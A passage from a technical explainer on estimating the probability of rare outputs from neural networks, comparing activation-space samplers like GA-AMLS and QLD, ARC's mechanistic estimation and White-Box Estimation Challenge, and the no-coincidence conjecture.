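The new scores don't show whether GA-AMLS would beat MHIS if both had the fitted correction. It might not, because the correction can remove only a bias that all tokens share, and GA-AMLS's errors vary more from token to token than QLD's.

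QLD does better at $\alpha = 2$ because it tends to overestimate. Its loss on most distributions is about 5, the same as for an estimate 400 times too high. GA-AMLS's errors center closer to the truth, but an estimate a thousand times too low has a loss of almost 1,000, so a few of these can dominate its average loss. Parulekar and Liu recommend an even higher $\alpha$ for auditing catastrophic risks, which would make QLD score better than their own method for the outputs that matter most. An auditor could instead multiply every GA-AMLS estimate by a safety factor, but a factor large enough for the worst tokens would make most of the other estimates far too high.

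GA-AMLS has its largest advantage on the rarest tokens. For tokens with 5 to 19 hits in the reference runs, its loss at $\alpha = 1.5$ was 18 or 19 at each model size, while QLD's was between 95 and 139. For tokens with at least 2,000 hits (probabilities above about $5 \times 10^{-7}$), QLD had the lower loss on the two-layer model (15 against 89) and the four-layer model (10 against 31). GA-AMLS's lead on the rarest tokens is less impressive than it looks, because the loss limits the penalty for very low estimates. Estimating zero for one of these tokens gives a loss of only about 33 to 67, so a method that always returned zero would also have beaten QLD on them.

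A fixed guess would have done better than any of these methods. The benchmark's targets all have probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, so a constant guess of $10^{-7}$ would never be wrong by more than a factor of 100. At $\alpha = 1.5$ its loss is at most 16.2 per token, and about 4.6 on average if the targets are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Every average in the table is higher than that. Parulekar and Liu report no such baseline. The guess isn't usable in practice, because nobody would know the range in advance, but its lower loss is a reason not to take a single raw estimate from GA-AMLS or QLD at face value.

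### Consistent answers under the wrong distribution

GA-AMLS gives nearly the same estimate each time it runs, even when that estimate is badly wrong. Parulekar and Liu repeated its runs, as they did for QLD, and the typical standard deviation between runs was at most 0.10 in $\log_{10}$ units, or about 26%. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since 23 stages with 2,000 independent activations each would give a relative error of about 13%. But the average error varied much more across tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 in the same units, or factors of 5 to more than 1,000, so averaging more runs would hardly help.

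Poor mixing could produce such errors if the copies stayed too close to the survivors they came from. Parulekar and Liu found little sign of this. The moves had acceptance rates close to the intended 57%, and an activation's score stopped resembling its earlier values after about 9 to 13 of the 900 steps in each stage. These checks would miss a failure in which two separate regions produce the target and the population reaches only one of them. Still, the prior is the more likely cause, because even with perfect sampling, GA-AMLS would converge to the target's probability under the prior, which may differ from its probability under $D$.

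Parulekar and Liu varied the prior on 12 tokens from each of three distributions, using the two-layer model. For hexadecimal strings, they counted how many estimates were at least a thousand times too low:

| Prior | Severe underestimates, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0 |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom (default) | 1 |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 6 |
| Gaussian | 11 |

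The prior made much less difference on English words and on Python code ending in a colon. Parulekar and Liu conclude that heavy tails are essential for reaching the rare regions.

The test may not isolate the effect of heavier tails, though. The pseudocode gives each Student-t coordinate a scale of 1, which implies a variance of 3 with three degrees of freedom, 1.67 with five and 1.25 with ten. Whitened activations have a variance of 1, so the heavier-tailed priors are also wider. If a token's margin depends on many coordinates, the extra width could matter more than the shape of the tails. Raising a Gaussian's variance from 1 to 1.67 changes the probability of exceeding 6 from one in a billion to 1.7 in a million. LayerNorm cancels part of any uniform widening, so the effect here is probably smaller. Still, a Gaussian prior with the same variance would be a fairer comparison. The same doubt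 applies to the 5.12-fold advantage over Gaussian priors in the tuning runs.

GA-AMLS shares QLD's independence problem, and its default prior makes a stronger assumption. QLD keeps any dependence among the 511 dimensions of the larger of its two parts, whereas GA-AMLS's default prior treats all 512 coordinates as independent and gives them all the same shape. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that independence remains a limitation, but argue that an explicit prior is at least easy to inspect and replace. When they tried a prior in which coordinates tend to be extreme together, severe underestimates on the hexadecimal strings fell from 8% to 0%, a change of one token out of 12.

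### Activations that no input produces

A language model has a finite number of inputs of a given length, so only a finite set of activations can occur. The prior spreads probability over the whole space, including activations that no input produces. Suppose half of all inputs contain a certain word, and one whitened coordinate depends only on whether the word is present. That coordinate is always 1 or −1, but the default prior would give values above 3 a probability of about 1.5%. If the target output occurred only at such values, GA-AMLS could estimate a positive probability for an output that the model never produces.

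The estimate could also be too low if a few unusual inputs produce the target from activations that have almost no probability under the prior.

Parulekar and Liu reduce the problem by whitening with statistics from real inputs, which keeps the prior centered on ordinary activations. But the method has to leave that region to reach a rare output, and it never checks whether an input could produce the activations it ends with. Parulekar and Liu call this a fundamental limitation of activation-space methods, including QLD, and advise combining the estimates with tests on actual inputs. In Webb and colleagues' version, by contrast, every success is an image, so one can run it through the classifier again.

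Later work on staged sampling stays closer to real text. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) draws its samples from the model's ordinary text generation and can use internal representations, but only to measure progress. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) collects prompts and responses of increasing severity without access to the internals.

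### The price per target

GA-AMLS uses 800 to 1,000 times as many arithmetic operations per target as QLD, and takes three to seven times as long as ITGIS or MHIS. Parulekar and Liu measured 408 seconds per target for GA-AMLS on the two-layer model. At that rate, estimating all 256 targets for one distribution would take about 29 hours, compared with less than 6 minutes for QLD.

Nearly all of this computation goes into calculating the logits. Every attempted move requires multiplying a vector of 512 numbers by a matrix with 48,262 columns, which takes about 25 million multiplications. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of layers, because GA-AMLS reuses the recorded activations and works only with the end of the model, while ITGIS and MHIS have to run the whole model for every sample. GA-AMLS could therefore need less computation than they do on a model with a hundred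 layers, but nobody knows whether its prior would fit such a model's activations. Parulekar and Liu tested it only on the benchmark's three small transformers.

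## Can the probability be worked out from the weights without running the model?

For wide networks with random weights, the probability can be worked out without running the model, often with far less computation than sampling takes. For trained networks the problem is mostly unsolved, even for some with only a few hundred weights. Unlike QLD and GA-AMLS, a mechanistic estimate doesn't need activations from real runs of the model.

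### Independence as the default

An exact calculation would have to track every dependence among hundreds or thousands of activations, which is infeasible for all but tiny networks. A practical method therefore needs a rule for which dependences to ignore. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes treating quantities as independent until someone points out a reason to think they aren't. The resulting estimates rest on heuristic arguments rather than proofs, and they can change when someone notices a new connection.

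Wu illustrates this by estimating the number of valid Sudoku grids. There are $9^{81}$ ways to put a digit in every cell. A random row contains each digit exactly once with probability about 1 in 1,068, as does each column and each three-by-three box. Treating all 27 conditions as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 valid grids, which is plainly wrong. A better argument starts from grids whose boxes are correct. Each row or column is then correct with probability about 1 in 353, and the estimate rises to about 15,000. The true number is about $7 \times 10^{21}$.

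Much of the remaining gap arises because 6 of the 18 conditions are redundant. Three rows that run through the same three boxes contain each digit three times in all, so if two of the rows are correct, the third must be too. The same holds for columns. Dropping the redundant conditions raises the estimate to about $3 \times 10^{19}$, which is still more than 200 times too low because the other conditions aren't fully independent either.

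The earlier estimate of $10^{-18}$ for a catastrophe that requires three one-in-a-million conditions is also a heuristic argument. If someone notices that the second condition holds half the time when the first does, the estimate becomes $10^{-6} \times 0.5 \times 10^{-6}$, or $5 \times 10^{-13}$, which is 500,000 times higher.

The rule doesn't specify when the search for connections can stop. Christiano, Neyman and Xu hoped for a universal estimator, a program that takes any formally defined quantity and a list of arguments about it and returns a best guess. Wu notes that nobody had built one as of 2025, and that selectively chosen arguments might lead such an estimator to almost any wrong answer.

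Unlike sampling, such an estimator also wouldn't generalize from examples. Suppose a function takes 100 bits as input, and a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0. If someone runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, a sampler would put the average near 1. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) holds that a mechanistic estimator should answer $100/2^{100}$, because it has no reason yet to change its estimate of 0 for the inputs that weren't run. If the function does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, and the estimator would need that explanation to give the right answer. This fits ARC's broader conjecture that, given suitable explanations, mechanistic estimates can always at least match sampling.

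### One neuron by hand

The simplest networks for this kind of calculation are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are also components of transformers. Each layer of an MLP computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, then applies a fixed function to each sum separately. In this research, the function is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

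Suppose a neuron's weighted sum $z$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Write $z = \mu + \sigma u$, where $u$ is a standard normal variable, $\varphi$ for the height of its bell curve and $\Phi$ for the area to the left of a point. Only values of $u$ above $-\mu/\sigma$ give a positive $z$, so the average output is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ReLU}(z)] = \int_{-\mu/\sigma}^{\infty} (\mu + \sigma u)\,\varphi(u)\,du = \mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

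With $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$, this is $1 \times 0.691 + 2 \times 0.352 = 1.396$. Applying ReLU to the mean alone would give 1. This is too low because ReLU sets negative values to zero, which raises the average.

The formula works just as well for a neuron that almost never fires. With $\mu = -10$ and $\sigma = 1$, it gives an average output of about $7 \times 10^{-25}$, whereas an estimate from any feasible number of samples would be exactly zero.

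### Covariance propagation

The next layer forms weighted sums of many such outputs, so the calculation must track how they vary together. If the outputs have mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the next layer has weights $A$ and offsets $b$, the sums have mean exactly $A\mu + b$ and covariance exactly $A\Sigma A^\top$, whatever the distribution of the outputs.

Leaving out the covariances can cause large errors. Suppose two neurons both output $\text{ReLU}(z)$ for the same standard normal $z$, and a third neuron subtracts one from the other and applies ReLU again. The third neuron's output is always 0. A calculation that tracked only means and variances would treat the first two neurons as independent, give their difference a standard deviation of 0.83, and predict an average output of 0.33. Including the covariance makes both the variance of the difference and the predicted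 output 0.

For each layer, covariance propagation calculates the means and covariances of the weighted sums, then those of the ReLU outputs, assuming the sums were jointly Gaussian. The means and variances of the outputs have simple formulas like the one above. The covariance of two ReLU outputs has no closed formula, because it involves the two-dimensional normal distribution, but a computer can find it numerically. Wu considers numerical calculation acceptable here even in a deductive method, because a two-dimensional problem is small enough to cover thoroughly.

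This method belongs to a broader class that Wu's thesis calls deduction-projection estimators. The deduction steps are exact, so all the error comes from the projection steps, which replace a distribution that has become too complicated with the closest member of a simpler family. Here the family is all Gaussian distributions, and the closest one by Kullback–Leibler divergence has the same means and covariances as the original.

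That error can be large for a single neuron. The output of $\text{ReLU}(z)$ for a standard normal $z$ is exactly zero half the time and never negative, but the Gaussian with the same mean and variance is negative 25% of the time. In a wide network with random weights, the error is much smaller at the next layer, because each neuron there adds up hundreds of such outputs, and a sum of many small, weakly dependent terms is approximately Gaussian.

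Covariance propagation had done poorly on the benchmark's trained transformers, but Wu had more success with a similar approach on very small trained networks. Wu tried to improve the accuracy of a small recurrent network, which processes its input one item at a time, on a toy algorithmic problem. Accuracy on a fixed set of examples gives no gradient to follow, because a tiny change in the weights almost never changes any of the network's answers. Developers therefore usually train on cross-entropy loss, a smooth substitute that falls as the network assigns more probability to the right answer. Wu instead trained on a deduction-projection estimate of the accuracy itself, which does change smoothly with the weights, and this often worked better than cross-entropy. Wu calls this the first compelling experiment in which a deductive estimator beat a standard machine-learning method, though it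 concerned average accuracy rather than rare events.

### Cumulants as corrections to the bell curve

Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. For a single variable, the third cumulant measures lopsidedness, and the fourth measures how heavy the tails are.

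These corrections matter more in the tails than near the middle. Take a variable with mean 0, variance 1 and a third cumulant $\kappa_3$. To a first approximation, the chance that it exceeds $x$ is

$$1 - \Phi(x) + \frac{\kappa_3}{6}\,(x^2 - 1)\,\varphi(x).$$

With $\kappa_3 = 0.1$, a slight asymmetry, the probability of exceeding 3 is 44% higher than the Gaussian value, and the probability of exceeding 6 is 4.6 times the Gaussian value. At 6, the corrections this formula omits would also matter.

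Cumulant propagation carries these numbers through the network along with the means and covariances. The obstacle is their quantity. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 second-order cumulants, 16.8 million third-order and 4.3 billion fourth-order, if different arrangements of the same neurons are counted separately.

Through theoretical work, Wilson Wu and colleagues found a less obvious difficulty in handling a neuron's variance. (Gabriel Wu, who wrote the thesis and the 2024 paper with Hilton, is a different person.) The effect of ReLU on a covariance is an infinite series in powers of that covariance, and the algorithm has to cut the series short. For two different neurons in a random network of width $n$, the covariance is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$. At width 256 that is 1/16, and its cube is 1/4,096, so omitting the later terms causes little error. But a neuron's covariance with itself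 is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so the omitted terms don't shrink either. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate the terms with repeated neurons separately. When they removed this step and one related adjustment, making the network wider no longer reduced the error.

### Faster than sampling on random networks

In Wu and colleagues' setup, every layer has width $n$, the inputs are standard normal, and there are no offsets. Each weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian with variance $2/n$, a common initialization for ReLU networks. The algorithm receives the weights of one particular network and estimates its average output over random inputs. Most theoretical work on wide networks instead averages over random weights for a fixed input.

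One run of such a network takes on the order of $n^2$ operations, since each weight matrix has $n^2$ entries. Sampling requires about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs for a typical error of $\varepsilon$, so it takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, a factor of $n$ less.

Covariance propagation shows how working from the weights can take less compute than sampling. In a network of width $n$, multiplying the covariance matrix by the weights takes about $n^3$ operations per layer, as much as $n$ runs of the network. The squared error is then of order $1/n^2$, which sampling would need about $n^2$ runs to match. At width 256, if we ignore constant factors, covariance propagation uses as much compute as 256 runs and is as accurate as sampling with 65,536 runs.

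The theorem has several conditions:

- The number of layers stays fixed while the width grows.
- The activation functions are polynomials. ReLU isn't one, though Wu and colleagues believe that the proof would extend to it with more effort.
- The target for the squared error is at most of order $1/n^2$, and doesn't shrink faster than every fixed power of $1/n$. For looser targets, they prove only that a mechanistic estimate can match sampling, up to constant factors.
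- The error is an average over random weights, so the estimate for an individual network could be much worse.

The theorem gives no guarantee for any particular width, so Wu and colleagues also tested ReLU networks up to 256 wide. They tracked cumulants up to fourth order and used 17 billion samples per network as the ground truth. At width 256 with two hidden layers, their best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four hidden layers the factor was around 10 to 100, and the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that some runs matched sampling's error with less than 1/100 of the operations. With eight hidden layers, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling.

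These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the new algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because ARC did not seriously try to optimize them. Wu and colleagues report that a small share of the operations takes up most of the running time, and they expect that better code could fix this.

Deduction also beats sampling on some problems other than random networks. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report a smaller, logarithmic speedup on several, such as estimating what fraction of inputs satisfy a random logical formula. They had conjectured that a speedup of this kind is always possible, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample.

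### Rare events in random networks

A probability is the average of a function that equals 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, so the same algorithms apply to rare events. Wu and colleagues took networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a step function, which outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the input exceeds 3. They tracked cumulants up to third order, which took about as many operations as running the network on $N = 5{,}695$ samples.

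At a probability of about 1 in 570,000, which is 100 times lower than $1/N$, the algorithm's relative error was under 30%. Sampling would have a relative error of about 1,000% with the same number of operations, and would need about 6.3 million runs, 1,100 times as many, to reduce it to 30%. The algorithm beat sampling and three other baselines down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower than $1/N$, or about 1 in 57 million.

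The 30% is the relative error for a group of cases, not for each estimate. Wu and colleagues sorted 205 random networks by the event's true probability into seven groups, each spanning a factor of ten, and divided the typical error in a group by the typical probability. Both numbers depend mostly on the more likely events in the group, so the relative error could be considerably larger for the least likely events.

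The event is also much simpler than the one in the language-model benchmark. It depends only on whether one number passes a threshold, while a target token has to score higher than 48,261 other tokens. In a wide random network, the number compared with the threshold is already close to Gaussian, and the third-order cumulants correct the Gaussian approximation. The experiment shows that estimates corrected this way can remain accurate well into the tail, unlike the Gaussian fits on language models.

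### Why training breaks the approximation

In a random network, nothing singles out a particular group of ten neurons, so a dependence among all ten is usually weak and the algorithm can ignore it. But training selects weights that do something useful, which can make specific dependences among many neurons strong.

As an extreme example, suppose that ten activations are each $+1$ or $-1$, and any nine of them behave like independent coin tosses, but the product of all ten is always $+1$. Their cumulants up to ninth order match those of ten independent tosses. But exactly nine of the ten can never be $-1$, because the product would then be $-1$. An estimate that stopped at third order would treat the ten as independent and give this impossible event a probability of about 1%. A layer of 256 neurons has about $10^{24}$ tenth-order cumulants, far too many to track, but tracking only the one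 that matters would be easy if the algorithm could identify it.

ARC calls this kind of extra information "advice". It compares its program to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. The inductive step would be a procedure that updates the advice after every training step, so that it always identifies the dependences the estimator should track. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the same plan as watching the training process to detect structure as it appears. One idea is for the advice to describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated. For example, if a network starts by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse, the advice may need to describe the scrambled result instead of the weights.

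The plan is at an early stage. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has put together a collection of small trained networks for testing such ideas, all with fewer than 1,500 parameters. In *AlgZoo*, ARC writes that matching sampling with a mechanistic estimate on most of the larger ones, including a network with 432 parameters, would be a "major research breakthrough". The random networks in the tests above are far bigger, with four hidden layers of width 256 and about 328,000 weights, so the main obstacle seems to be the structure of trained networks rather than their size.

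### Training a network on the estimate

The estimates change smoothly with the weights, so they can replace sampled losses in training. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this with distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. Both networks were MLPs with four hidden layers. The teacher had random weights and a width of 16, and the student had a width of 8. Ordinary distillation runs both networks on random inputs and adjusts the student to reduce the difference between their outputs. Mechanistic distillation instead calculates the expected difference from the two sets of weights and reduces it by gradient descent.

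The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary distillation at a similar number of operations per step. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be because their guarantees cover only random networks, and the student stops being random as soon as training starts. The small widths probably hurt too, since the approximations improve as networks get wider. The demonstration shows that a network can be trained on a mechanistic estimate without running it on any inputs. It didn't involve a rare event, so it doesn't test ARC's hope that such training could remove dangerous behavior that never shows up in samples.

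### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Even for random networks, the algorithms get worse as layers are added. Wu and colleagues conjecture that when the algorithms track cumulants up to order $K$ in a network with $L$ hidden layers, their squared error (relative to the variance of a single run) is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$. ARC joined with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, to run a public contest in 2026 for better methods for deep networks, with more than $150,000 in prizes.

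Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each neuron in its last layer. Any method is allowed, including sampling. AIcrowd ranks the programs by their squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget they use, with a lower limit on that share so that inaccurate programs can't win by using very little compute. The budget counts operations instead of seconds. The final ranking uses a fresh set of networks, so leaderboard scores are provisional.

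In the first full round of the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s White-Box Estimation Challenge, the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. ARC had said in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* gives the details of the first round: the networks were 256 wide and 32 layers deep, and the budget for each was 272 billion operations, enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs.

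*A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey that one participant compiled with the help of language models, gives some of the reasons. Tracking third-order cumulants gave a 46-fold advantage at 4 layers but only a 1.3-fold advantage at 32, and the fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. One contestant's covariance propagation did 340 times worse than sampling with the same budget. Errors in the estimated means shrink very little from one layer to the next, so they accumulate over 32 layers.

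The strongest published entries ran the network but chose the inputs cleverly. Doubling the input of a ReLU network without offsets doubles its output, so a formula can account for the input's length and only its direction has to vary. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, replaced random directions with a fixed set spread evenly over the sphere. The entry scored 4.2 times better than the plain sampling reference, partly because its squared error was 2.7 times lower and partly because it used less of the budget.

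According to the survey, the leaders had squared errors roughly a hundred times lower than the best published result, and none of them had explained how. They may have found a much better algorithm, but errors that small are close to the noise in the contest's reference values, so they may partly have matched that noise. The rerun on fresh networks can distinguish these possibilities, but AIcrowd was still carrying it out for Phase 1 when Phase 2 opened.

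For Phase 2, which closed to entries on October 17, the organizers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep so that cumulant methods would be more competitive. This lowered the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues had beaten sampling. If their conjecture about depth is right, the change reduces the limit on the squared error of a third-order method by a factor of about 500. The Alignment Research Center also encouraged such methods with a separate prize for the best algorithmic contribution. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, it is less interested in entries that rely heavily on sampling.

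*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a Phase 2 entry from August, combines the two approaches in a weighted average of 75% covariance-style propagation and 25% sampling. On 100 public networks, this cut the error score by about 25% from its baseline while using 9% of the budget. Averaging helps because the propagation errors come from the Gaussian approximation and the sampling errors come from chance, so they partly cancel.

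The contest gives little direct evidence about rare events because it scores estimates of average outputs, where sampling works best. With 65,000 runs, sampling estimates an ordinary average to within about 0.4% of the standard deviation of a single run, but it usually misses a one-in-a-million event. A mechanistic method could lose this contest and still be better for estimating low probabilities, provided that its errors in the tail stay small at the same depth. Wu and colleagues used only four hidden layers in their main test of this condition.

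## How hard is the problem in theory?

Low-probability estimation is intractable in the worst case. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can get within a fixed factor of the right answer for every network. Few computer scientists believe that P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. But this result is weak evidence about the networks people actually train, and it doesn't rule out a fast method that is given an explanation of how the network works. Much of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) theory concerns whether such explanations always exist.

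### Networks that encode logic puzzles

The hardness argument starts from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. A ReLU network can compute any such formula. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "not $x$" is $1-x$, "$x$ and $y$" is $\text{ReLU}(x+y-1)$, and "$x$ or $y$" is $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x-y)$. The network needs only about one neuron for each "and" or "or" in the formula.

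Now feed the network random bits, and let the target behavior be an output of 1. For a formula with $n$ variables,

$$\Pr[\text{output is } 1] = \frac{\text{number of satisfying assignments}}{2^n}.$$

This probability is zero if the formula can't be satisfied and at least $2^{-n}$ if it can. An estimate that is always within some fixed factor of the true probability must be zero in the first case and positive in the second, so it would solve satisfiability. An exact calculation would count the satisfying assignments, which computer scientists believe is even harder.

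Knowing in advance that the probability is positive doesn't help. A formula with 100 variables can be extended with 20 new ones so that the new formula is true whenever the old one is, whatever the values of the new variables, and also when all 120 variables are true. If the old formula has no solution, the new one has exactly one, so the probability is $2^{-120}$. If the old formula has a solution, the new one has at least $2^{20}$, so the probability is at least $2^{-100}$, about a million times higher. An estimate within a factor of 1,000 of the truth would therefore show whether the old formula has a solution. Adding more variables would widen the gap, so even very crude estimates are infeasible in the worst case.

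The argument doesn't apply to additive error. About 2,500 random runs will estimate any probability to within roughly 0.01, whatever the network computes. That error is far too large for a one-in-a-billion event, but random sampling makes ordinary averages easy to estimate even for networks that nobody understands.

Worst-case hardness also doesn't show that typical cases are hard. Counting the solutions of a formula is intractable in general, yet the Alignment Research Center has a mechanistic method that competes with sampling on random formulas. The same approach works for the permanent of a matrix of random 1s and −1s, which is also intractable to calculate exactly in the worst case. Wide random networks are another example. Complexity theory offers little guidance on trained networks, which are neither random nor chosen to be as hard as possible.

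### Estimating what nobody can find

The earlier SHA-256 example shows that estimating the probability of an output can be much easier than finding an input that produces it. Nobody knows a method for finding an input with a chosen hash that is much better than trying about $2^{256}$ (roughly $10^{77}$) inputs, so naive sampling, ITGIS and MHIS would all give an estimate of zero. But each of the 256 bits matches the chosen one half the time, which gives an estimate of $2^{-256}$.

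The accuracy of this estimate depends on the inputs. Suppose SHA-256 behaves like a random function. If the inputs are strings of 512 random bits, each hash has about $2^{256}$ inputs, give or take $2^{128}$, so the estimate is off by only about one part in $10^{38}$. If the inputs are only 256 bits long, there are as many inputs as hashes. About 37% of hashes have no input and therefore a true probability of zero, another 37% have exactly one input, and the rest have two or more. The estimate of $2^{-256}$ is still right on average, but nobody could tell which hashes have a probability of zero. Distinguishing zero from nonzero probabilities is also what makes the worst case intractable, but a good estimate doesn't require it.

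Nobody has proved that SHA-256 behaves like a random function. The estimate relies on the presumption of independence, and it would be wrong if some hidden structure in the function made certain hashes much more common than others. A method that works this way therefore needs some assurance that when its default estimate is badly wrong, there is a reason that someone could identify and supply to the method.

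### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed an informal principle of this kind: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect an explanation, though not necessarily a proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned the principle into a formal conjecture in 2023, and its researcher Eric Neyman published the conjecture in February 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

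The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which transform a string of bits through a series of small gates that each map inputs to outputs one-to-one. The circuit $C$ takes $3n$ bits and returns $3n$ bits. It has the property $P(C)$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. The conjecture is that there exists a verifier $V$, an algorithm that receives a circuit $C$ and a string $\pi$ (the advice), runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

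- For every circuit $C$ with the property, there is some $\pi$, of length polynomial in the size of $C$, that makes $V$ accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no $\pi$ makes $V$ accept.

The property counts as an outrageous coincidence because a random circuit is so unlikely to have it. Of the $3n$ input bits, the last $n$ must be zero and the other $2n$ are free, so there are $2^{2n}$ inputs to consider. If the circuit acts like a random one-to-one function, each of their outputs ends in $n$ zeros with probability $2^{-n}$. Treating the outputs as independent, the chance that none of them does is

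$$\left(1-2^{-n}\right)^{2^{2n}} \approx \exp\left(-2^{-n}\cdot 2^{2n}\right) = e^{-2^n}.$$

With $n = 20$, about a million of the inputs should give such an output, and the chance that none does is about $10^{-455{,}000}$. Neyman suggests drawing random circuits with $n^2$ layers of $n$ three-bit gates. At $n = 20$ there are fewer than $10^{70{,}000}$ such circuits, so one wouldn't expect any of them to have the property by chance.

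Some circuits do have the property, though. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns $n$ final zeros into $n$ final ones. The estimate above fails for this circuit because the circuit is nothing like a random function, and one sentence is enough to explain why it has the property. According to the conjecture, every circuit with the property has an explanation that is short enough to write down and quick enough to check.

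### Why the conjecture allows mistakes

If the second condition covered 100% of the circuits without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every formula with no solution has a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists, and ARC, think NP = coNP is false.

The argument again encodes satisfiability. Given a formula $F$ on $n$ bits, we can build a circuit that takes three $n$-bit blocks $(x, y, z)$, leaves them unchanged if $F(x)$ is true, and flips every bit of $z$ if $F(x)$ is false. When $z$ is all zeros, the output ends in $n$ zeros only if $x$ satisfies $F$, so the circuit has the property exactly when $F$ has no solution. (The footnote in the post says "satisfiable" where it should say "unsatisfiable".) *Quantum Uncomputation of Clean and Dirty Ancilla Qubits* (2026) proves a similar hardness result for deciding whether a reversible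 circuit stays reversible when some of its inputs are fixed at zero and the matching outputs are ignored.

Allowing mistakes on 1% of random circuits makes the verification problem much easier. Suppose a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other $2n$. Only $2^n$ patterns then matter, and each gives an output ending in $n$ zeros with probability $2^{-n}$. The expected number of such outputs is one, so the circuit has the property with probability about $1/e$, or 37%. A verifier that never made mistakes would have to distinguish the 37% of these circuits that have the property from the rest. The verifier in the conjecture can accept them all once $\pi$ identifies the unchanged bits, because such circuits make up far less than 1% of random ones.

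The figure of 99% is somewhat arbitrary. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC suspects that the conjecture would still hold with an exponentially small error rate. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, from March 2025, proves that under an extra assumption the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. But a polynomial-time verifier can't have an arbitrarily small error rate unless NP = coNP, because there are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so a small enough error rate means no errors at all.

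### What the conjecture means for estimation

The property can be restated as a low-probability estimation problem. The input is chosen at random from those that end in $n$ zeros, and the target behavior is an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. The default estimate is $2^{-n}$, and $P(C)$ means that the true probability is zero. If the conjecture is true, there is a short piece of advice that shows the circuit is unusual whenever the default estimate is this wrong. An estimator could in principle use that advice to correct the estimate.

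This is still a long way from a working method, because the advice could exist without anyone being able to find it. The conjecture also covers only estimates that are too high, whereas the danger with AI models is an estimate that is too low. ARC believes the informal principle in both directions, but a proof of the formal statement would establish only one. The conjecture matters to ARC mainly as a test of the general idea. Neyman writes that a refutation might lead ARC to stop believing neural networks are explainable in its sense, and to change its research direction.

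### Arguments for and against

The main argument in favor is the calculation above. If chance can't account for the property, something else must. ARC also has a little experimental evidence. When it generated small random circuits that had the property, the reason they had it was immediately obvious. But small circuits have little room for complicated reasons, so this is weak evidence about large ones.

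An easier version of the conjecture, about triangles in random graphs, is true. The graph has three groups of $n$ points, and each possible link between different groups exists with probability about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With $n = 10{,}000$, there should be about a million triangles, give or take a thousand. If a large graph has more than about $n^{1.75}$ triangles (10 million here), there is always a short piece of advice that lets a verifier detect the anomaly faster than counting the triangles. ARC concluded that this setting was too simple to test the principle, and moved on to circuits.

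ARC acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think the circuit conjecture is false. One commenter on the post objects by citing Gödel's speed-up theorem, which shows that some true statements have only extremely long proofs. ARC replies that the advice only has to show that the circuit might have the property, not prove that it does. The commenter answers that any fixed system of heuristic reasoning will also have blind spots, and that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them.

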